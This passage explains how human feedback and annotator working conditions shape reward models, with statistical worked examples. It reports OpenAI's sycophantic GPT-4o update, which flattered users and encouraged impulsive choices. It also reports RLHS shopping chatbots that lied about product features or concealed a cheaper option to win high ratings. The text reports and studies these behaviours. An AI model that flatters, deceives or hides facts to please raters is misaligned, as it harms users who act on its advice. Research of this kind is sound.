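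Even recognising feedback is hard. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found that more than half contained feedback. This is far above the 18% in *WILDREWARD*, partly because they also counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback. With their best instructions, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback messages, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. A stronger model may do better, but the amount of feedback found in a dataset depends on the definition and the labeller.

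Liu and colleagues also trained assistants on the feedback. Simply encouraging praised answers and discouraging criticised ones gave mixed results. For example, Vicuna-7B, a small open model, stayed at about 6.1 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, its score fell from 26.0 to between 21 and 24.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each criticised answer, using either the original request alone or the request and the complaint, and trained the assistants on the rewritten answers. With WildChat data, including the complaint raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered its WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4. They suggest that a model trained on complaint-based rewrites learns to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the request already states exactly what the user wants.

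These results don't contradict Peng and colleagues' success in *WILDREWARD*, where the gains appeared when a reward model scored new answers during training. Liu and colleagues instead trained assistants directly on old conversations.

### Estimating whether a user is paying attention

Side-by-side choices are easier to interpret than messages, but a user in a hurry may click on either answer just to continue. To detect this, Cai and Li propose that the company generate one answer with a stronger language model and the other with a weaker one, then track how often each user picks the stronger model's answer. Someone who reads both answers should pick it more than half the time, while someone who clicks at random will pick it half the time.

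They write this as

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.9, a user who picks the stronger model in 45 of 50 choices has an estimated η of 1, and a user who picks it in 30 of 50 has an estimated η of 0.25.

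The two models must differ clearly in quality. With 50 choices, the 60% share has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If μ is 0.9, the standard error of η is about 0.17, which is low enough to identify the careless users. If μ is 0.6, it is about 0.7, and the estimate is useless. Cai and Li pool information across users to make better use of short histories. Their algorithm starts with a guess at how attentiveness varies in the population, uses it to estimate each user's η, revises the guess from those estimates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

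The choices alone can't separate η from μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a μ of 0.6, or barely attentive with a μ of 1. Cai and Li therefore assume μ is known and the same for everyone. They suggest that engineers or language experts estimate it by labelling a few dozen examples.

Assuming the same μ for every user is risky. A careful user might have a μ of only 0.6 because her questions are so easy that both models answer them well, or because she likes the weaker model's shorter answers. If the company assumes 0.9, it will estimate her attentiveness at 0.25 and may discard her labels. Across a whole population, this would remove labels from people with unusual needs or minority tastes along with the random clicks. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by subject, such as mathematicians and chemists, and estimating μ for each group. This would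 help with differences in subject but not with differences in taste within a group.

The method detects random error but not systematic bias, so a user can also look attentive without reading anything. For example, if the stronger model usually writes longer answers, someone who always picks the longer one gets a high η.

Cai and Li's experiments used 400 simulated users. Their attentive choices came from an existing reward model and their careless ones from a coin toss. In one simulation, a fifth of the users were mostly careless. Cai and Li kept the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness and trained an assistant on their choices. This raised the share of prompts on which the assistant beat its untrained version from 63% to 67% on one prompt set and from 67% to 73% on another. These wins were decided by the same kind of reward model that produced the attentive choices. The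 results show that the estimation works when users behave as the formula assumes, but real users may not behave that way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a shared bias in user feedback on a very large scale. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the assistant noticeably more sycophantic. The assistant flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and explained the problem in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

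According to the second post, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. OpenAI still considered this signal useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But it believed the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

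An extra signal can do this if its weight is large enough. For example, if the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 below an honest one and the thumbs signal scores it 1 above, a thumbs weight of 0.3 leaves the flattering answer 0.2 behind. A weight of 0.6 puts it 0.1 ahead, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data, so its account is an informed diagnosis.

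The tests before release also relied partly on users' immediate reactions. The small share of users who took part in a trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. In its first post, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

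OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the metrics look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers test models before release. Most of these changes concern how OpenAI checks a finished model. They make it more likely that someone notices a bias in user feedback, but they don't remove the bias from the labels.

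### Engagement

Engagement is an even less direct sign of quality than a thumbs up. A man may prolong a conversation by asking more about withdrawal symptoms because he finds the assistant useful, or because answer A frightened him by exaggerating.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, studied one form of engagement, votes on question-and-answer sites. They collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit and ranked each only against other answers to the same question, because raw vote counts depend heavily on how many people see a post. Answers with more votes tended to have more emotional appeal and more memorable wording. Explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes.

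When asked to write for higher engagement, language models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step justification, which did not match what attracts votes. A predictor trained on these AI-written answers did not work on real ones, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.04 for four families of models.

The voters were readers, who may never have acted on the advice, so the study is only indirect evidence about people using an assistant. Still, its results imply that a reward model trained on votes would probably learn to reward emotional and memorable writing more than sound reasoning, and that developers can't replace real data with a language model's predictions of what people respond to.

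### Judging before and after the consequences

Users give most feedback before they know how the assistant's advice turned out. For example, a customer may rate an assistant highly for telling her that a cheap television has the feature she wants, then discover when she unpacks the television that the feature is missing. Training on her first rating rewards the assistant for raising her expectations, whether or not they are justified.

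*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines two ways to value a conversation. Both start from the user's utility, which is the sum of the rewards she receives from her later actions, with rewards further in the future counting for less.

- The foresight value is the utility expected under the user's own beliefs at the end of the conversation.
- The hindsight value is the utility expected under a separate model of the world, which hasn't seen the conversation.

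The conversation affects both the foresight and hindsight values by changing what the user does, such as which television she buys. It also affects the predicted result of that purchase, but only in the foresight value. An assistant can therefore raise the foresight value by making her believe something false, whereas the hindsight value rises only if she makes a better choice according to the world model.

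Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation uses a language model to simulate the customer's decision and its outcome, instead of waiting for real consequences. The evaluator gives feedback after seeing the simulated decision and outcome. This hindsight feedback differs from asking someone to reflect again on the same information, because the evaluator learns something new.

The main test was a simulated shop in which the chatbot, but not the customer, could see the features of three products, such as televisions. The customer needed one particular feature and sometimes wanted the lowest price. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose between the two conversations in each pair. The researchers collected 10,000 of these choices for training in each setting. They also tested similar chatbots that gave advice on restaurants and online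 courses.

They measured the customer's true utility as follows:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys a product without the required feature | −1 |
| Buys a product with the feature | Lowest suitable price ÷ price paid |

A customer who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $1,438 therefore gets 0.77.

A chatbot based on Llama-2-7B and trained with immediate feedback learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71, meaning that customers would have done better to leave the shop without buying anything. With hindsight feedback, true utility was 0.18 and satisfaction was 0.41, so a company that measured only satisfaction would have chosen the harmful chatbot.

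### The human study

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, one trained with each kind of feedback. Each person had an assigned requirement, asked about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

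| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same and didn't predict the large differences that followed. This is strong evidence that immediate satisfaction can mislead when the assistant knows things that the user can't check. It is weaker evidence about real customers, because participants judged ten invented shopping scenarios with an assigned requirement and didn't spend their own money. The chatbots had also learned from simulated customers.

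The researchers checked the simulation by giving each of ten scenarios to 30 people. The language model preferred the same shop as the human majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. The ten matches are not conclusive, because a simulator that matched the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios in about 6% of such tests.

### What depends on the simulation

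A less accurate simulation still helped in the shop. True utility was 0.12 when the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own underlying model simulated the outcomes, 0.18 when the larger model did, and −0.71 with immediate feedback. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying.

That argument removes only one incentive, and a wrong simulation can still have other effects. A simulator that wrongly treats stopping sertraline overnight as harmless will produce good outcomes for men who stop, and the reward model will learn to favour answers that persuade them to stop. The assistant can then get a high reward by steering users towards choices that the simulator overrates, without deceiving anyone about the outcome. This was hardly possible in the shop, where the outcome depended on a table of product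 features, but medical outcomes are much harder to predict.

The simulation must also look far enough ahead. *RLHS* includes a proof that cutting it off after N steps changes the difference between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is how much each later step counts relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The man's depression might return months after he stops his tablets, so a simulation of his first week could favour the wrong answer. The proof also assumes that the simulated steps are correct.

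Finally, an assistant can still benefit from hiding whatever the simulation doesn't reveal. In most experiments, customers learned only about the product they had bought. In one conversation, a chatbot trained this way told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 one had them too. She bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, so her feedback would not show that she had overpaid. Liang and colleagues also tried revealing the features of all three products, which solves this problem in a shop but is rarely possible elsewhere.

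Developers could avoid the simulation by asking real users later. A month after the conversation, the man could report whether he stopped, how he felt and whether the answer had helped. His report would reflect what actually happened, but developers would have to wait for it, and people who had relapsed might be less likely to reply. He also couldn't say how he would have felt after the other answer. To find out which answer leads to better results, developers would have to give each one to a random group of users. They could justify this only if they had good reason to think both answers were safe.

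## Setting the conditions under which people annotate

Developers have little control over how carefully users give feedback, but they control nearly all the conditions hired annotators work under, including how long an annotator has, what she earns, how many items she judges in a sitting and what is on her screen. If she has thirty seconds to compare the two answers about stopping sertraline, she will probably judge by tone and pick answer A, which sounds more confident. With five minutes and a patient leaflet, she could find out that A exaggerates.

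Poor conditions can add random error, which developers can partly offset by collecting more labels, or systematic bias, which they can't.

### Quick choices and slow ones

Algorithms trained on human behaviour often predict something other than what their designers want. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, give the example of an algorithm that learns a radiologist's in-the-moment diagnoses when its designers want her reflective judgment. A reward model trained on hurried labels would likewise learn annotators' quick reactions instead of their considered judgments.

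Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether hurry makes an algorithm more prejudiced. They assume that someone chooses an item recommended by a person outside her own group with

probability = sigmoid(u × (1 − b))

where u is how much she would like the item and b is her bias, which is larger when she chooses quickly. For her own group, b is 0. If u is 1, she picks an own-group item 73% of the time. A bias of 0.1 lowers this to 71% for other groups, and a bias of 0.3 lowers it to 67%.

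In their experiments, people chose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a named stranger. The names signalled race and gender, and the researchers assigned them at random, so a name revealed nothing about the film. They told some participants that they had five minutes, which wasn't much, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told the others that they had 15 minutes, which was plenty. They then trained one recommendation algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The table shows how much people and algorithms favoured the participant's own group.

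| Experiment | Rushed choices | Unhurried choices | Algorithm trained on rushed choices | Algorithm trained on unhurried choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 981 people | 3.1 points | 1.4 points | 2.7 places higher | About 1 place higher |
| 753 white men | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | 3.3 places higher | 1.9 places higher |

Both algorithms trained on rushed choices were more biased, but the evidence that rushing caused this is weaker than it looks. In the first experiment, the gap between 3.1 and 1.4 points is only about one and a half times its standard error, judging by the reported significance levels. In the second, rushed participants favoured their own group slightly less than unhurried ones did, and neither figure differed clearly from zero.

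Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages away the noise in individual choices and turns small differences into a ranking, so a bias can be easier to detect in its output than in the data. This explains why the algorithms in the second experiment showed a bias at all, but not why the one trained on rushed choices was more biased when the rushed choices themselves were not. Chance may have played a part, since each algorithm came from a single training sample.

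They also audited Facebook. The News Feed, which learns from quick reactions to posts, ranked posts from friends of another race lower, even after accounting for how much users said they wanted to see each post. The friend suggestions, which learn from slower decisions, showed no detectable bias. The pattern fits the theory, but the two algorithms differ in many other ways.

Agan's registration of a follow-up, *Automating Automaticity: Online Lab Experiments* (2025), describes two larger experiments with 1,600 white men in each. The rushed group gets five minutes in one and one minute in the other, because the researchers do not know how much time pressure produces automatic choices. The design can reliably detect a change in bias of 2.1 points, which is more than the 1.7 points in the original experiment, so a null result would not rule out an effect as large as the original. The registration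 had no results when last updated in July 2025.

### Checking labels suggested by an AI

Many projects now have an AI system suggest a label and ask a person to check it. This saves time, but an annotator who sees a plausible suggestion may accept it without working out the answer herself.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this with 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and had to decide whether the figure was right. Scope 3 covers a company's indirect emissions, for example from business travel. The researchers had written all the suggestions themselves and took the correct answers from expert labels.

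They varied three conditions at random, which gave eight groups:

- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Annotators who rejected a suggestion either had to enter the correct value or did not.
- Half the annotators could win a bonus of £0.75 for being in the most accurate 10%.

The researchers measured accuracy on the remaining seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. The accuracy of the first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to how people judged the later ones.

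People rejected fewer suggestions when they had to enter the correct value. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. A regression that controlled for annotators' characteristics showed no difference in accuracy. The extra work therefore changed which mistakes people made more than how many. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that neither answer takes more effort than the other.

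The bonus didn't improve accuracy, but this was a weak test of whether pay matters. A one-in-ten chance of £0.75 is worth 7.5 pence on average, less than 4% of the £1.95 everyone received for the task.

The correlation between time and accuracy was below 0.04, and annotators spent an average of 55 seconds both on tables they got right and on tables they got wrong. But when the researchers divided people into four groups by total time and controlled for other characteristics, the slower groups were more accurate. A few people who left the page open could explain the difference between these results, since very long times distort a correlation but not a grouping. Slower annotators caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers did not assign times at random, so careful people may have taken longer, and the result does not show that giving everyone more time would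 help.

The kind of error mattered much more. Annotators caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. On another table, the suggestion was correct, but only 21% of annotators got it right, because recognising this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

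Annotators did worse on the rule-based items than the 50% they would have got right by guessing. Most of them made the same mistake, and a majority vote makes such mistakes more common. If three people judge independently, a majority will catch 91% of the spelling errors but only 23% of the rule-based ones.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these errors the suggestions caused. Some annotators would probably have misunderstood the rules anyway. Some participants had taken a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, and the more sceptical among them missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. People who had not taken the survey performed much like those who were enthusiastic about AI. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people's errors were more systematic when they checked suggestions than when they worked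 without them. Annotators may agree only because they all saw the same suggestion, so agreement between them is a poor check on their accuracy.

Developers can get some of the savings without showing annotators the AI's labels. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), researchers wanted to find the few lines in chatbot answers that push back against a user's factual error. They had a language model label the lines and used those labels to choose a useful sample. They then removed the labels, shuffled the sampled lines and gave them to annotators, with the rest of each answer visible in grey.

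The same project did use human suggestions, because training ten people to spot such rare phrases would have taken too long. Annotators working in other languages first saw the lead annotator's labels on an English translation and could override them. When the Hindi and Yoruba annotators both disagreed with the lead annotator, the lead annotator turned out to be wrong. That is encouraging, but looking at disagreements can't reveal mistakes that everybody copied.

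### Pay and session length

Paying per item rewards speed. At 50 cents a comparison, an annotator who takes one minute earns $30 an hour, while one who takes three minutes to check the facts earns $10. Annotators usually respond by settling for an answer that is good enough instead of weighing all the options, which survey researchers call satisficing.

The evidence that higher pay or bonuses improve labels is less clear. Beck and colleagues report that payment for performance increased engagement in some earlier studies and had no effect in others, and that higher fixed payments have not consistently improved quality either. Hourly pay is still a sensible default because it removes the reason to hurry. Bonuses for agreeing with the majority reward annotators for guessing what others will choose, so developers should be careful with them, especially when they want people's own views.

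Long sessions can make annotators tired and careless, but there is little direct evidence on how long is too long for this kind of work. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that ten tables may be too few to show fatigue. Their annotators spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, but practice could explain the faster pace as easily as declining effort.

Fatigue mainly adds random error if the items come in random order. If the safety items always come last, tired annotators will label them less accurately, and the reward model may learn less about safety than about anything else. Random order also lets developers measure fatigue by comparing labels from the start and end of sessions, since the later items aren't systematically harder.

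### Same posts, different screens

Even the arrangement of questions on a screen can change the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers to one of five layouts and asked them to judge whether Twitter posts contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. All five layouts used the same definitions and the same 3,000 posts, and three people labelled each post in each layout.

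| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| One screen each, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| One screen each, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All posts for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All posts for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators who saw the questions about hate speech and offensive language together marked the fewest posts as hate speech and the fewest as offensive. People who judged up to 50 posts for hate speech before starting on offensive language marked 4.6 points fewer as offensive than people who did the tasks in the opposite order. The researchers suggest that the later labels might be worse because of fatigue, though they saw no matching effect on models that predict hate speech.

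Kern and colleagues deliberately treated no set of labels as correct, so their experiment shows that the choice of layout matters, but not which of these layouts to choose.

The researchers also trained versions of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout. The models trained on the one-screen labels were the least accurate at predicting offensive language, with an average accuracy of 77.2% across posts with and without the label, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the other layouts. Their predictions also agreed less with those of the other models (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 to 0.75) than the other four sets of predictions agreed with one another (0.86 to 0.90). The differences for hate speech followed no such clear pattern. Surprisingly, models did no better on test labels collected with their own layout, so they had not simply learned patterns specific to that layout.

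Developers can't use published figures to correct for such effects, because their direction can change from one experiment to the next. In a 2022 experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, the one-screen layout produced more offensive-language labels (40.0%) than the two-screen layouts (35.4% and 33.8%). The reverse happened in 2023. In the 2022 experiment, people also marked 46.6% of posts as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

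A layout that lowers every rating by the same amount does little harm to a reward model that only has to rank answers. Changing the layout halfway through a project does more harm. If annotators rated answers about medicine before the change and answers about cooking after it, a regression reward model would learn the effect of the layout as a difference between the two subjects. Developers should therefore choose a layout before they start, use it throughout the project and publish it with the data.

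The order of the two answers in a comparison is easier to deal with, because randomising it turns order bias into random error. Suppose annotators unknowingly add 0.2 to whichever answer they read second, which would be consistent with the slight lead of second answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. If the stronger model's answer is always second, the reward model will learn an undeserved advantage of 0.2 for that model's style. If the order is randomised, an answer compared with an equally good one will get 55% of the labels when it is second and 45% when it is first, which averages to 50%.

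Developers also need to record the order in which annotators do tasks. Beck and colleagues cite their *Order effects in annotation tasks* (2024) as evidence that this order changes the labels. They could not check for the effect in their 2025 experiment because the software had not saved the order of the tables.

### Training, sources and "cannot tell"

Annotators in the emissions experiment had three screens of instructions and two worked examples, but most still missed the errors that depended on the rules, so reading the rules is evidently not enough. A short practice set that covers every rule and explains each mistake would at least reveal misunderstandings before they affect the training data.

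A qualifying test can also screen out people who don't apply the standard well. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), researchers had 15 fluent speakers of each language rate how certain 15 answers sounded. They kept the six whose ratings were closest to the researchers' own and chose the final three from these. Even a short test can separate people fairly well. If the pass mark is 12 out of 15, about 65% of people who are right four times in five will pass, compared with about 9% of people who are right three times in five.

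This kind of selection suits projects where annotators apply a written guideline. In projects that ask for annotators' own views, it would remove people who disagree with the developers.

Access to sources should matter most when annotators judge factual quality. Without a leaflet on sertraline, a layperson can judge two answers about the drug only by their wording. None of the experiments described here compared annotators who had sources with annotators who didn't, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The emissions experiment, whose annotators could always scroll down to the rules, suggests that the benefit could be small if people don't use the sources they have. Asking annotators to mark the sentence they based their judgment on would show whether they had used the source.

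Some annotators won't be able to decide even then. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can shift the distribution of answers dramatically, because it lets people without an opinion say so. Forcing undecided annotators to choose is risky when they guess the same way. Suppose 80% of annotators can judge accuracy, and 60% of these choose the more accurate answer. The other 20% can't judge it and all choose the less accurate answer because it sounds more confident. The more accurate answer then gets 48% of the labels and loses. If the undecided annotators could have answered "cannot tell", it would have won with 60% of the remaining labels.

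Developers could require these annotators to name the missing fact, as with "it depends", but the emissions experiment suggests that people avoid an answer that brings extra work. Asking everyone for one short reason is fairer. An annotator who picks answer A, for example, would name the fact that decided the choice.

### Confident and flattering wording

Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They suspected that complex language would have a similar effect, because readers may take it as a sign that the writer is intelligent and therefore right. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* extends the concern about this systematic bias beyond English.

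Developers can check their own data for a bias toward answers that sound certain. In the 2025 study, individual annotators agreed 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the language, with the final classification of how certain an answer sounded, and a trained classifier did almost as well. A project could therefore score every answer for certainty and check whether annotators prefer the more certain one too often in pairs that experts consider equally accurate.

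Flattery works in a similar way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of existing preference data, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. They also describe concurrent work by Shapira and colleagues on when training makes this worse. To a first approximation, agreement with the user becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the rest. In symbols,

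change in the share of agreeing answers ≈ p × (1 − p) × gap / λ

where p is the share before training, the gap is the difference in average reward, and λ is again the strength of the training penalty. If half the answers agree with the user, the gap is 0.2 and λ is 1, the share rises to about 55%. With a weaker penalty it rises further.

Better working conditions may not remove this bias. An annotator with more time and a leaflet can find the exaggeration in answer A, but she may still like its congratulations.

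### Whether strain changes what annotators reward

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strain makes annotators favour comforting answers. They predict that these answers will acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and delay any practical suggestion. The idea draws on psychological research on how people use their own mood as information when they judge something, but it remains a hypothesis. Reports of psychological strain come mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

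Annotators might bring the strain with them from other work, such as labelling violent material for the same contractor, or develop it while judging conversations about abuse or self-harm. In the first case, their labels should depend on what they did before the session. In the second, their labels should drift as they judge more distressing prompts.

The proposed audit examines finished models from outside. It uses 200 prompts, divided equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and cases on the border between offering support and refusing. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. One of the measures is

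(V + 1) / (R + 1)

where V is the number of sentences that validate the user's feelings and R is the number that move on to coping strategies, outside help or solving the problem. An answer with four validating sentences and one practical suggestion scores 2.5, while an answer with two of each scores 1. The hypothesis predicts high scores on prompts about distress and ordinary ones on neutral prompts. A model that had merely learned to be warm would be warmer everywhere.

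A planned pilot will test whether the measures work on three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. It can't show that strained annotators had any effect, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the model's training comparisons. A model might also be emotionally engaging because a company designed it that way. A direct test needs records of individual annotators. The hypothesis would lose support if their labels stayed stable over time after accounting for topic, model version and instruction changes.

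Developers who employ annotators can keep such records and assign distressing prompts at random. Breaks, psychological support and limits on distressing material are worth having for the annotators' sake, whatever the data show.

### Settings to start from

These settings are starting points. For example, the limit of 50 items comes from the number of posts each annotator saw in Kern and colleagues' study, and nobody has shown that it is the best limit for comparing chatbot answers.

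| Condition | Initial setting | Likely error if the setting is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No limit, with the time recorded | Random error from haste, and bias towards whatever people notice first |
| Pay | By the hour | Random error, or bias if a bonus rewards agreement |
| Session | Up to 50 items, in random order | Mostly random error, but bias if one kind of item always comes late |
| Answer order | Random and recorded | Bias if fixed |
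| Layout | One question per screen, unchanged throughout | Bias |
| Training | Practice on every rule, then a short test | Bias where people share a misunderstanding |
| "Cannot tell" | Available, with the same work as any other choice | Bias if undecided people all go by style |
| Sources | One short document, with the deciding sentence marked | Bias towards answers that sound right |
| AI suggestions | Hidden until the annotator has answered | Bias, because everyone sees the same mistakes |

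### A pilot with two conditions

Before paying for a full dataset, developers can test the settings they are least sure of. Suppose they want to know whether a 60-second limit and a leaflet affect how people judge the accuracy of medical answers. They can compare four groups of annotators: one with only the limit, one with only the leaflet, one with both, and one with neither.

A pharmacist prepares 100 pairs in which one answer is clearly more accurate. Each pair needs two versions, one in which the accurate answer sounds more confident and one in which the other answer does. The developers randomly assign 200 annotators to four groups of 50. Each annotator judges 20 pairs and sees only one version of each. This produces 4,000 labels, or five for each version in each group.

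The share of labels that go to the accurate answer can hide the cause of the mistakes, even though it is the obvious measure to compare. The figures below are invented.

| Condition | Accurate answer chosen when it sounds more confident | Accurate answer chosen when it sounds less confident | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| Time limit that adds random error | 70% | 54% | 62% |
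| Time limit that adds bias | 81% | 46% | 63.5% |

The overall figures for the two kinds of time limit are nearly the same. To tell them apart, the developers can assume that accuracy adds *a* points to an answer's score and confident wording adds *c*. The log-odds of the two shares are then *a* + *c* and *a* − *c*. Without a limit, the shares are 75% and 55%, with log-odds of 1.10 and 0.20, so *a* is 0.65 and *c* is 0.45. A limit that adds random error shrinks both by about a quarter, to 0.50 and 0.34. A limit that adds bias leaves *a* almost unchanged at 0.64 but raises *c* to 0.81.

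If labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the difference in overall accuracy between the groups with and without a time limit has a standard error of about 2 points, so the pilot should detect an effect of 6 points or more. It is less able to detect whether the leaflet's effect depends on the time limit. Annotators with only 60 seconds may not have time to read the leaflet, so it might help only those without a limit. The pilot would reliably detect this only if the leaflet's benefit differed between the two groups by about 11 points or more.

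If the time limit adds only random error, the developers can keep it and spend the savings on more labels. If it raises c, they should give annotators more time.

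## Measuring whether the labels are reliable

The pilot can measure accuracy because a pharmacist has already decided which answer in each pair is right. Most labels have no answer key, so developers have to measure consistency instead, by checking whether two people give an item the same label and whether one person gives it the same label twice.

### Agreement between people

Suppose two annotators each judge whether 100 chatbot answers are harmful.

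| | Second annotator: harmful | Second annotator: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First annotator: acceptable | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90% of the answers, which sounds excellent. But each of them calls only 10% of answers harmful, and two people who did that at random, without reading anything, would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

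kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. If each annotator had called half the answers harmful and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

Kappa is therefore hard to compare between datasets. Two annotators who each mislabel 5% of answers at random would produce roughly the table above if 5% of the answers were truly harmful. If half the answers were harmful, the same two annotators would get a kappa of 0.81. A low kappa can mean that annotators are careless or that nearly all the items belong to one category, so developers should publish the full table alongside kappa.

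When two answers are compared in random order, chance agreement is close to 50%, so kappa is about twice the agreement rate minus 1. The 65% agreement that Pitis and colleagues report for two-way comparisons therefore corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.30.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from all the labels would differ. Here, 20 labels are "harmful" and 180 are "acceptable", so two draws differ 18.1% of the time and alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.181, or 0.45. With two annotators who label everything, alpha and kappa are nearly the same, but alpha also works when many annotators each label only some of the items. For ratings, developers can count each disagreement as the squared difference, so that a gap of 4 points weighs 16 times as much as a gap of 1.

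### Agreement of one person with herself

Two people may disagree because one of them slipped or because they hold different views. Repeating items helps to separate these causes. Suppose an annotator has a settled answer to every item but records the wrong one at a rate e, at random and independently each time. She gives the same label twice if she slips neither time or both times:

repeat agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

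If her labels match on 82% of repeated items, e is 10%. In general,

e = (1 − √(2 × repeat agreement − 1)) / 2

The estimate is rough for a single person. With 20 repeated items, an agreement of 82% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so e ranges from 5% to 16% within one standard error either way. This is precise enough to spot someone who is guessing but not to rank careful annotators. With 500 repeats pooled across annotators, the range narrows to about 9% to 11%.

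Developers learn more by combining the two kinds of agreement. Suppose annotators agree with themselves on 82% of comparisons but with each other on only 65%. If each annotator departs from their settled answer 10% of the time, which would explain the 82%, two annotators will agree on 82% of the comparisons where their settled answers match and on 18% of those where they differ (when exactly one of them slips). An overall agreement of 65% then implies that their settled answers differ on about 27% of comparisons, and more careful work wouldn't remove that part of the disagreement.

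The formula underestimates the error rate when an annotator remembers her earlier answers. If an annotator with a true error rate of 10% remembers half of the repeated items and copies her first answers, the agreement rises from 82% to 91%, and the formula gives an error rate of 4.7%.

Unequal difficulty also makes labels look more accurate than they are. Suppose the annotator makes no errors on 80% of the items and guesses at random on the other 20%. Her average error rate is again 10%, but her labels match on 90% of repeats, so the formula gives 5.3%. Unequal difficulty always biases the estimate downward, because errors concentrated in a few very hard items cause less disagreement than the same number spread evenly. Developers can reduce this bias by estimating e separately for easy and hard items.

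### Ten people asked again after three days

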